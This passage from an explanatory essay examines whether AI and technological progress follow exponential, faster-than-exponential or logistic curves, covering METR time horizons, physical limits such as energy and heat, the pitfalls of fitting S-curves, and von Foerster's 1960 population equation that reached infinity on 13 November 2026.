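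Both curves can fit the milestones so far because they differ mainly in the future. If the last few gaps between milestones were 80, 40, 20 and 10 years, continued acceleration would make the next gaps 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. On a logistic curve whose midpoint is now, the gaps would lengthen again to roughly 20, 40 and 80 years. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on Felten's post for Princeton CITP, thought it almost impossible to predict an inflexion point from the shape of the curve until the point is very close.

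People remember recent events better than distant ones and tend to think them more important, which weakens both men's data. A historian could list one event for every tenfold step back in time, from 10 billion years ago to 1 billion, 100 million and so on, down to 10 years ago. The gap after each event would be 90% of the event's age, so the gaps would shrink in proportion to age and form a straight line on Kurzweil's graph, which has logarithmic scales. But someone who followed the same rule in 1900 would have found history accelerating towards 1900.

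Choosing different milestones can even reverse the result. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought that progress had slowed because the inventions of his own lifetime had made much less difference than those of his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. One reader of his article at first had the same impression, but tried to list the exceptions and found dozens.

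Historical growth rates are better evidence because nobody has to decide which events were important. Christiano's figures for the human population show a long acceleration, but the population's growth rate has fallen since the 1960s.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Even complete and unbiased data can look linear, exponential or infinite depending on the scale. Ord calls this measure-dependence and illustrates it with chess. In the Elo rating system, every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. Chess programs have gained points at a roughly constant rate, so their progress is linear in Elo but exponential in their odds against an opponent of fixed strength. A program that gains 50 points a year improves those odds by about 33% a year.

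Both descriptions are valid and predict the same game results, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants to know how the improvement affects the outcome of games may prefer odds, but the data don't show that odds measure chess ability better than Elo does.

Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Ord noted that this holds for any two measures that can only become infinite together.

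Other measures don't have this relationship, and then one can become infinite while the other does nothing unusual. Suppose a system's reliability rises steadily from 90% to 100% over ten years. The average number of tasks between failures is 1 divided by the failure rate:

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
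| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is the hyperbola from the comparison of five curves, multiplied by ten. Its mathematical singularity in year 10 means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. A perfectly reliable system may be hard to build, but it isn't paradoxical.

Ord borrowed the term "coordinate singularity" from physics for such cases. It means an infinity that comes from the way people measure something and disappears when they choose better coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing there was really infinite. But the infinity at the centre remained whatever coordinates they chose.

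He thought the same could happen with measures of AI efficiency. Even unlimited computation might not help a system in fields where nobody has a clear way to score its answers, so efficiency could go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the modern counterpart to Kurzweil's graph. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated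 a doubling time of about four months for a stricter horizon that requires 80% success.

Unlike computation per dollar, the time horizon measures what AI systems can do, so there is no need to infer intelligence from hardware. The calculation still requires a target, such as a task that takes a person a full working year of 2,000 hours. That is 375 times as long as 320 minutes, or about 8.6 doublings. The table shows how long reaching this and other targets would take, counting from November 2025.

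| Target | Doublings from 320 minutes | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.9 | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 13.9 | 3.4 years | 4.6 years | 7.4 years |

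The horizon reaches a working year around the end of 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, and in the middle of 2030 if it doubles every 196 days. The choice of doubling time can matter more than the choice of target. At the faster rate, AI would reach a horizon of a whole working life sooner than it would reach a single working year at the slower rate. Which rate to use depends on whether progress permanently sped up around 2024, and extending the trend can't show whether it did.

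Errors in the starting level have much less effect. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its analysis, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. A 20% reduction delays every date in the table by about a month at the fast rate and two months at the slow one.

More seriously, METR can't measure most of the range in question. Its longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and it considers estimates above that unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" by the spring of 2026. Going from 320 minutes to 16 hours takes about 1.6 doublings, so METR can't use its current tasks to confirm the other seven doublings needed to reach a working year.

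A success rate of 50% is also low for most work. Suppose a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. With a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, it could complete tasks of about 640 hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 29 hours with 99% reliability. An employer who couldn't easily check the results might not trust it with more than a few days' work.

Ord compared the time horizon to the average time between failures. The time horizon could go to infinity if AI systems became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long the tasks were. Those systems might still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from new experience, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computation.

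He also doubted that longer horizons would by themselves shorten the generation time of AI research. The horizon measures how long a task an AI system can handle, not how quickly the system finishes it. Two systems with the same time horizon could both complete a task that takes a person a year, one in an afternoon and the other in six months, and the first would speed up the research loop far more.

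## The objection that nothing physical grows exponentially forever

Any date calculated from a doubling time assumes that the doubling continues until then. A common objection to the singularity is that the doubling can't continue that long, because anything physical that grows exponentially eventually runs out of something it needs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls such growth "ultimately unsustainable" because each doubling adds as much as all the previous ones combined. The arithmetic is correct (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is 15, and the next term is 16), but it doesn't by itself show that growth must stop. The objection also depends on physical limits, and there are several.

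### Space, information and heat

The most general limit comes from the speed of light, c. As Sandberg pointed out, a civilisation that expands in every direction for t years can reach a volume of at most 4π(ct)³/3. That volume grows at a relative rate of 3/t, which is 2.3% a year after 130 years and 0.3% a year after 1,000. Colonising space therefore can't sustain any fixed percentage growth in the use of matter or energy.

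The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, given its size and the energy inside it. For a system that weighs one kilogram and measures about a metre, Sandberg put the bound at around 10^43 bits. The largest solid-state drives hold about 10^15 bits, so storage would have to double about 93 times to reach the bound. At one doubling every two years, that would take less than 190 years.

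Computing also produces heat. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A leading AI chip uses a few hundred million times as much energy for one calculation, but each calculation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that ratio. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum, but ordinary computers do erase bits.

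### Two calculations

The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 19 trillion watts. If that grew by 2.3% a year, roughly its average rate since the 1960s, it would increase almost tenfold every century.

| Power used | Watts | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Present world energy use | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 390 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1,350 |
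| The output of 200 billion Suns | 7.7 × 10^37 | 2,490 |

Earth would become too hot for life long before people needed the Sun's whole output. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If they released as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight, Earth would have to radiate twice as much into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19%, or roughly 50 °C. The last row of the table is also impossible, because light takes some 100,000 years to cross our galaxy and nobody could collect the output of its roughly 200 billion stars within 2,490 years.

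The second calculation has a much closer limit. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. The largest one then used about 300 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, so growth since has been slightly faster than that trend.

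The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 million megawatts. That is about 3,700 times what Colossus 2 uses, or 11.9 doublings. If the trend continued, a single data centre would need 1% of the world's present electricity by the end of 2031, 10% by the spring of 2035 and all of it in 2038. The trend will have to slow before then, unless electricity generation grows far faster than it ever has.

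Computing power could keep growing after electricity use reached its limit, because improved chips do more computation per watt. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the computing speed of the leading machines doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every twelve. Better efficiency alone would have doubled their speed about every three years. With electricity use capped, computing power would therefore grow at about a quarter of its former rate, and growth would stop only when efficiency also reached a limit.

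### From an exponential to a logistic

The logistic equation adds a ceiling to exponential growth:

A' = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the growth rate when A is small, and K is the ceiling. The first term alone gives exponential growth. The second is tiny at first but increases with the square of A, and it equals the first when A reaches K, so growth stops there. The second term could represent crowding in a population, or a shortage of chips or data in AI research.

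To solve the equation, rewrite the right-hand side as kA(1 − A/K) and put all the terms in A on one side:

(1/A + 1/(K − A)) dA = k dt

Integrating both sides gives

ln(A/(K − A)) = kt + constant

so the ratio of the distance covered, A, to the distance remaining, K − A, grows exponentially for as long as the equation holds. Solving for A gives

A = K/(1 + ((K − A0)/A0)e^(−kt))

With A0 = 1, K = 5 and k = 0.125, this is the logistic curve from the earlier comparison of five curves. The yearly increase is greatest at the midpoint, where A = K/2.

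The next table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start at 1 and grow almost as fast at first. Their ceilings are 1,000 and 1,000,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
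| 20 | 999 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

After five years and a 31-fold increase, all three values are within about 3% of one another, although one curve's ceiling is a thousand times as high as another's and the third curve has no ceiling. With measurements accurate to 20%, nobody would notice a logistic falling short of the exponential until A was about a fifth of K, two doubling times before the midpoint. If AI systems' time horizons were on a logistic curve and doubling every four months, the slowdown would become noticeable about eight months before the midpoint.

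### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

The problem is worse if the curve might not be an exact logistic. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) considered S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and then slow. Even perfect measurements of the first half show only that the ceiling is at least twice the present level, because whatever sets the ceiling has not yet affected growth.

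People who fit S-curves anyway tend to place the midpoint too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the real midpoint arrived, each estimate of it was close to the date of the forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, so the researchers suggested treating them as lower bounds.

Real forecasts have failed in the same direction. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, while a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak. A study from July 2020 fitted a logistic model to Covid-19 and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. In both cases a limit existed, since oil is finite and a virus can't infect more people than there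 are, but the forecasters couldn't find it from the curve.

Knowing how the process works helps more than fitting the curve better. An epidemiologist who knows the size of the population and how many people each case infects can estimate a ceiling without the case counts, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI.

### Two attempts to find AI's ceiling

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nevertheless fitted an S-curve to AI progress, using METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve matched the existing data much better than METR's exponential did, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because they had minimised errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the longest ones most weight, while METR had minimised errors in their logarithms.

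The newest model in their data dated from November 2025, only five months after the supposed midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a misleading fit to place the midpoint that close to the end of the data. The fit also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. GPT-5 was released two months after the midpoint, and METR measured its horizon at the time as about two and a quarter hours. The ceiling should have been below five hours, but Claude Mythos Preview later reached 16 hours or more.

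*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reproduces METR's plot up to that model and still finds an exponential increase. It also finds that the plot's scale is uneven, because a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A change in the slope could therefore come from the choice of tasks, without any change in the pace of AI progress.

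Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the reasoning abilities that developers began to train explicitly in 2024. The first curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's plot ended in May, too early to test that prediction. Ge and colleagues offered the model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and noted that another breakthrough as important as reasoning would allow growth to continue.

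In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted the well-known AI systems built between 1950 and 2023 and fitted the running total with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI. The curve for the third wave, deep learning, reached its midpoint in mid-2024. They expected this wave to fade around 2035–2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough, and concluded that the singularity would not come in the foreseeable future.

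Jin and colleagues counted new AI systems, which doesn't measure what AI can do. A chess program from the 1990s and a model that writes software each count as one system, so capability could rise rapidly while the number of new systems stayed constant. They repeated the analysis with a count of AI papers and found a midpoint in late 2024, but this confirms only that publishing followed a similar pattern, since a count of papers doesn't measure ability either.

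The fit itself also gives reasons for doubt. The midpoint comes about six months after the data end, and the predicted total for 2040 is about twice that of 2023, so both estimates follow the familiar pattern of error. Jin and colleagues also fitted academic, industrial and joint projects separately and found midpoints between 2017 and 2022, all earlier than the midpoint for the total. The third-wave ceilings for those groups add up to about 1,190 systems, compared with 1,665 for the total. Systems outside the three groups might explain some of the gap, but the gap still suggests that the data don't determine the ceiling well.

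The comparison with other models is an even bigger problem for their conclusion. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, their model scored 168.55 for the total and a single exponential scored 443.68, which is good evidence against one steady exponential since 1950. But a "log-periodic power law", in which growth accelerates towards a critical date with faster and faster oscillations, scored 168.88, practically the same as their model. Johansen and Sornette had used such a curve to argue that the present era would come to an irreversible end. The same count of AI systems therefore fits both a wave about to fade and growth heading for a crisis.

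### How high the ceiling might be

One reply is that growth has a limit, but the limit may be many orders of magnitude above the present level. This is plainly true of the physical limits. The Sun produces about 20 trillion times as much power as people now use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that physics allows human intelligence at that power. At the same efficiency, the 946 megawatts used by Colossus 2 could run about 47 million brains. Engineers may never match the brain's efficiency, but no law of nature prevents them from building very large numbers of machines as intelligent as people.

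A higher ceiling allows much more growth but only a little more time for it. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold adds about ten doublings, which take ten years if the quantity doubles every year. The reply therefore doesn't show that growth can continue forever, but it does weaken the objection as an argument against a singularity, because ten more doublings could matter a great deal even if they take only a decade.

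The nearest limit on growth matters more than the ultimate physical one. Electricity could restrict AI data centres within a decade, as the second calculation showed, and a shortage of money or chips could do so earlier. These limits are easier to raise than those set by the laws of physics, but raising them takes time. A power station can take years to build, even if the software that will use its electricity is very intelligent.

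### One S-curve after another

Another reply, which Kurzweil made about computer hardware, is that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. The history of computing partly supports this, and Ge and colleagues showed mathematically how such a succession could produce nearly exponential growth. If several technologies multiply one another's effects, their growth rates add up. A technology that reaches its ceiling stops contributing to the sum, so total growth slows unless a new one starts growing. Earlier breakthroughs don't guarantee that another will arrive in time.

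Faster-than-exponential growth is even harder to sustain. In Bettencourt and colleagues' model of city growth, it requires innovations at ever shorter intervals. A city's output of wealth and ideas is proportional to X^β, where X is its population. If β is above 1, Sandberg explains, the time until the city needs its next innovation, or reset, is proportional to 1/X^(β−1).

Suppose β is 1.15, a typical estimate for economic output, and the city grows tenfold between resets. If the first cycle lasts 100 years, the second lasts 71, the third 50 and the eleventh about three. All the cycles together last 342 years, so growth could continue past that point only if people had completed infinitely many innovations by then. Each innovation takes some minimum time to invent and build, so at some point the next one will come too late. In the model the city then shrinks, though a real one might only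 grow more slowly.

This acceleration depends on β being above 1. If β equals 1, growth is exponential and the resets can come at regular intervals. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* summarises the evidence for a higher value: GDP, patents, wages, disease and crime all rise more than in proportion to a city's population. But *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* found that the result for patents depended on how cities were defined. Patents rose faster than population among places with more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 the data were compatible with proportional growth. The need for ever faster innovation is therefore less certain than the model suggests.

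### Whether knowledge has a ceiling

Some proponents accept that matter and energy are limited but doubt that knowledge is. Sandberg took this seriously because the physical limits on storing information are so high that they rule out little except an infinite amount. He also considered that the universe might contain only a finite number of useful facts. Each discovery would then leave fewer to find, and knowledge would follow a logistic curve. Nobody knows whether the number of useful facts is finite or, if it is, how large.

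Even if knowledge has no ceiling, it might grow slowly. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate discoveries is proportional to the logarithm of everything spent on research so far. If spending grows exponentially, first-rate discoveries therefore come at only a constant rate. If a lack of resources stopped yearly spending from growing, discoveries would continue forever, but each would take longer than the last.

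A more optimistic argument is that inventions could appear faster and faster because they combine earlier ones, and a set of M elements has about 2^M possible combinations. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) showed that a smooth equation based on this idea reaches infinity at a finite date. If inventions arrive in separate steps, the number of inventions stays finite at every date, as in Ord's model of AI development with a fixed generation time. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) found that the outcome also depends on how quickly technologies age. A singularity can arise when old inventions remain available for new combinations, but only under some conditions.

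Historical growth has been slower than the formula predicts. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents had grown roughly exponentially since 1900, while the number of distinct categories of technology had grown only linearly until 1980. Most combinations are presumably useless, and people need time to find the useful ones.

Kurzweil didn't expect infinite knowledge. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord quotes, he said it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce it. This was one reason he preferred a double exponential to a curve that reaches infinity, though a finite world can't sustain a double exponential forever either.

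### Growth that ends in a plateau

Ord also expected something to stop an intelligence explosion before it reached infinity. He listed six places where it could level off. The table shows each one and what might raise that limit.

| Ceiling | Why growth could stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
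| Intelligence per unit of resources | Even with the best hardware and algorithms, the solar system has only one star | Expansion to other stars, which is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | A different kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may not be the best possible way to use a computer | A different kind of AI |
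| Training data | Much useful information has never been written down | New observations and experiments |
| The first systems | The AI that begins the process may have flaws that stop it early | A better starting point |

An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of physics, and two explosions could end at different levels. Ord warned against assuming that any AI that had gone through an explosion would be almost perfectly rational or know nearly everything.

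Growth could also reach a maximum speed before it reaches a ceiling. Ord thought this likely because the feedback loops in AI research can't shorten forever. Designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades and improving the training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expected that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stayed the same. He described four phases that AI could go through:

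- Human researchers drive progress, and growth is exponential.
- AI takes over more of the research and the loop gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
- The loop can't get any shorter. If each trip still brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
- AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off along a logistic curve.

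Suppose each trip around the loop doubles A. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, A would become infinite after ten years. Instead, the loop reaches its top speed after 24 trips, or about 9.2 years, when A has grown almost 17 million-fold. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, A passes half the ceiling about six months later, and its growth then slows.

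A logistic curve never reaches infinity and eventually stops growing, so the objection is right about how growth ends, but the curve could still meet both conditions of the definition. It is self-reinforcing up to its midpoint, because every gain in A speeds up further gains. The change is irreversible if people can't return to their earlier way of life, and returning might be just as hard after growth had stopped.

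The physical limits rule out unending exponential growth in energy, matter or stored information, and an infinite amount of any of them, but they allow a large and rapid transition that ends at a finite level. To rule out such a transition, a critic would have to show that AI will reach a ceiling before it has radically changed human affairs. The critic can't show this by fitting a curve to past progress unless the slowdown is already well under way.

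## The population equation that predicted infinity for 13 November 2026

Nobody can yet check most models that reach infinity at a finite date, because the date is still to come, but the date for one of the oldest has passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day.

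Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They made the claim conditional in their subtitle, writing that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe population would become infinite and used the prediction to show that a population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble.

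### How cooperation leads to infinity

The usual model of an animal population was the logistic curve. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise. Von Foerster and his students thought the reverse might hold for people, who can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, they argued, humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population makes a stronger player. The growth rate, births minus deaths per person, would then rise with the number of people, N:

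growth rate = aN^(1/p)

Here a and p are positive constants. The yearly increase is N times the growth rate, or aN^(1+1/p), which is the growth equation with r = 1 + 1/p. Since r is above 1, N becomes infinite at some date T, and the solution is

N = C/(T − t)^p

To find C, T and p, they collected 24 independent estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the values that fitted best. The result was

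N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

With p so close to 1, this is almost exactly a hyperbola. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and the population doubles each time about half the remaining time has passed. (The paper puts the doubling time at 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

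The curve typically differed from the data by only 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction would be more accurate because they were extending the curve only 4% beyond their last data point. But that 4% measures calendar time. On their curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times by 2026.

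The curve also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his students pointed this out, and said that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

### Thirty years on schedule

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula | Growth rate the formula requires |
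|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% too high | 6.0% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 16 times too high | 72% |

For three decades, the formula's population estimates were slightly too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*. In 1975, the mathematician James Serrin asked whether "Doomsday" was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby wrote a letter titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Umpleby was right, since there were then about 5 billion people and the formula gives 4.7 billion.

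By 1987, however, the mechanism had already failed. In the mid-1960s world population was growing at slightly more than 2% a year, well above the 1.6% that the formula required, so the actual total rose above the predicted one. By the mid-1970s the two rates were about equal. After that the required rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, but the actual total stayed above the prediction until about 1993, so anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the break for nearly twenty years.

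The first critics expected the formula to fail much sooner. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. He was wrong. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) credits the formula with beating many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2000, however, it was less accurate than the best of them. The United Nations' middle projection from 1958 was about 6.3 billion people for 2000, based on birth and death rates by age instead of a curve fitted to the total. That was within about 2% of the actual number, whereas the formula was 14% too high.

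Demographers also objected that the population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The formula breaks this nine-month limit in May 2025, when it gives about 120 billion people. Women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of the world's population, so even if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25% a year. The formula exceeds this stricter limit from the end of 2022. These limits are biological examples of Ord's point about minimum generation times.

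### Why the pattern held for so long

A curve that fits two thousand years of data and then thirty years of new data probably reflects something real. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. An idea can benefit everyone once one person has had it, so if each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology, A, is therefore proportional to the population:

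A'/A = gN

Here g is a constant. The second part of the model comes from Malthus. Output is AN^α, where α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra farmer adds less than the one before. People have more children whenever income per person rises above subsistence, and the extra mouths bring it back down. The population therefore always grows to the largest size that technology can support, which is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The population's growth rate is then

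N'/N = gN/(1−α)

In Kremer's model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, N, so growth is hyperbolic. The model gives almost the same curve as the 1960 paper but replaces a general idea of cooperation with two claims that researchers can test separately.

Kremer compared population growth rates with population size from one million BC to 1990 and found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population until the second half of the twentieth century. The prehistoric figures are little better than guesses, so he also looked for a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted some 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated regions that had started with similar technology. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. The Old World then had about five people per square kilometre,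 the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On Flinders Island, off Tasmania, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. This order fits Kremer's model, but the comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

### What broke

The Malthusian part of the model failed. Women had 5.3 children on average in 1963 and about 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 or so that keeps a population constant in the long run. Technology kept improving, and the world could have fed many more people. But families had fewer children and used their higher incomes to live better and to educate the children they had, so output per person roughly tripled after 1960 while population growth slowed. Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income in poor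 societies but falls as income rises in rich ones.

Mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", because population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s.

The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. Some governments used force to bring it down, through sterilisation programmes in South Asia and China's one-child policy, but birth rates also fell in many countries that had no such policy. The paper was right that food production would keep up with the population, but wrong to assume that more food would always lead to more people.

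The blogger Scott Alexander applied this history to AI in an essay that became an episode of the Slate Star Codex Podcast (2019). He argued that hyperbolic growth stopped because richer societies no longer turned their wealth into more people, and so into more inventors. He suggested that AI could restore this link, since a company can spend its profits on computers that do research. He labelled the essay "very speculative", and the population data can't show whether AI will have this effect.

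### New fits, new dates

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023, plotting 1/N instead of N. For a hyperbola, 1/N equals (T − t)/C, a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date T, so any departure from hyperbolic growth appears as a bend.

Yakovenko found the straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and it pointed to infinity in 2030. Before 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, a mathematician with these figures in 1700 would have predicted a date more than a thousand years too late, and the 1960 claim about Charlemagne and Napoleon depended on treating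 two different patterns as one.

After 2000 the line bends away from zero. Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a curve that avoids the infinity:

N = C/√((T − t)² + w²)

With C = 263 billion, T = 2030 and w = 32 years, this formula gives almost the same values as a hyperbola long before 2030, then a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. It fits the data since 1700 well, but its forecast is doubtful. The formula is symmetrical, so the population must fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before. By 2062 it would be shrinking by about 1.6% a year. Only about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so death rates would have to double even if nobody had any more children. The 8.3 billion people reported in October 2026 already exceed the predicted peak, although part of the difference may come from Yakovenko's use of World Bank figures, which are slightly lower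 than those of the United Nations. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, borrowed an equation from the physics of glass. It makes the growth rate proportional to e^(KN), where N is the population, so a larger population speeds up growth if K is positive and slows it if K is negative. They found that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. If it had stayed positive, the population could have become infinite as early as 2053. The equation describes every period of history because they chose a different K for each, but it does not determine when K will change next.

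In 2001, Johansen and Sornette refitted the original formula using data up to 2000. For each of three singularity dates, they found a value of the exponent p that fit. The article *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the formula, in which even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well by eye if p is 1.17.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, p = 0.99 | Time of Christ to 1958 | 2026 |
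| Johansen and Sornette, p = 0.88 | Up to 2000 | 2030 |
| Johansen and Sornette, p = 1.01 | Up to 2000 | 2040 |
| Johansen and Sornette, p = 1.14 | Up to 2000 | 2050 |
| Zaccone and Trachenko, K above zero | Industrial Revolution to the 1970s | 2053 at the earliest |
| Yakovenko, early curve | 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later curve | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

Yakovenko argues that the data since 2000 rule out 2040 and 2050, but they do so only for his particular way of smoothing out the infinity. All the predicted dates between 2026 and 2053 come from a pattern that had already ended.

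### Whether the infinity meant anything

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises the view of Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, that a model's structure limits the results it can give, and that von Foerster exploited this to get a striking one. This criticism is mostly fair. His formula reaches infinity for every positive p, so no data could have made it predict a plateau. But the date did depend on the data, and it could have fallen thousands of years later if growth had not been accelerating.

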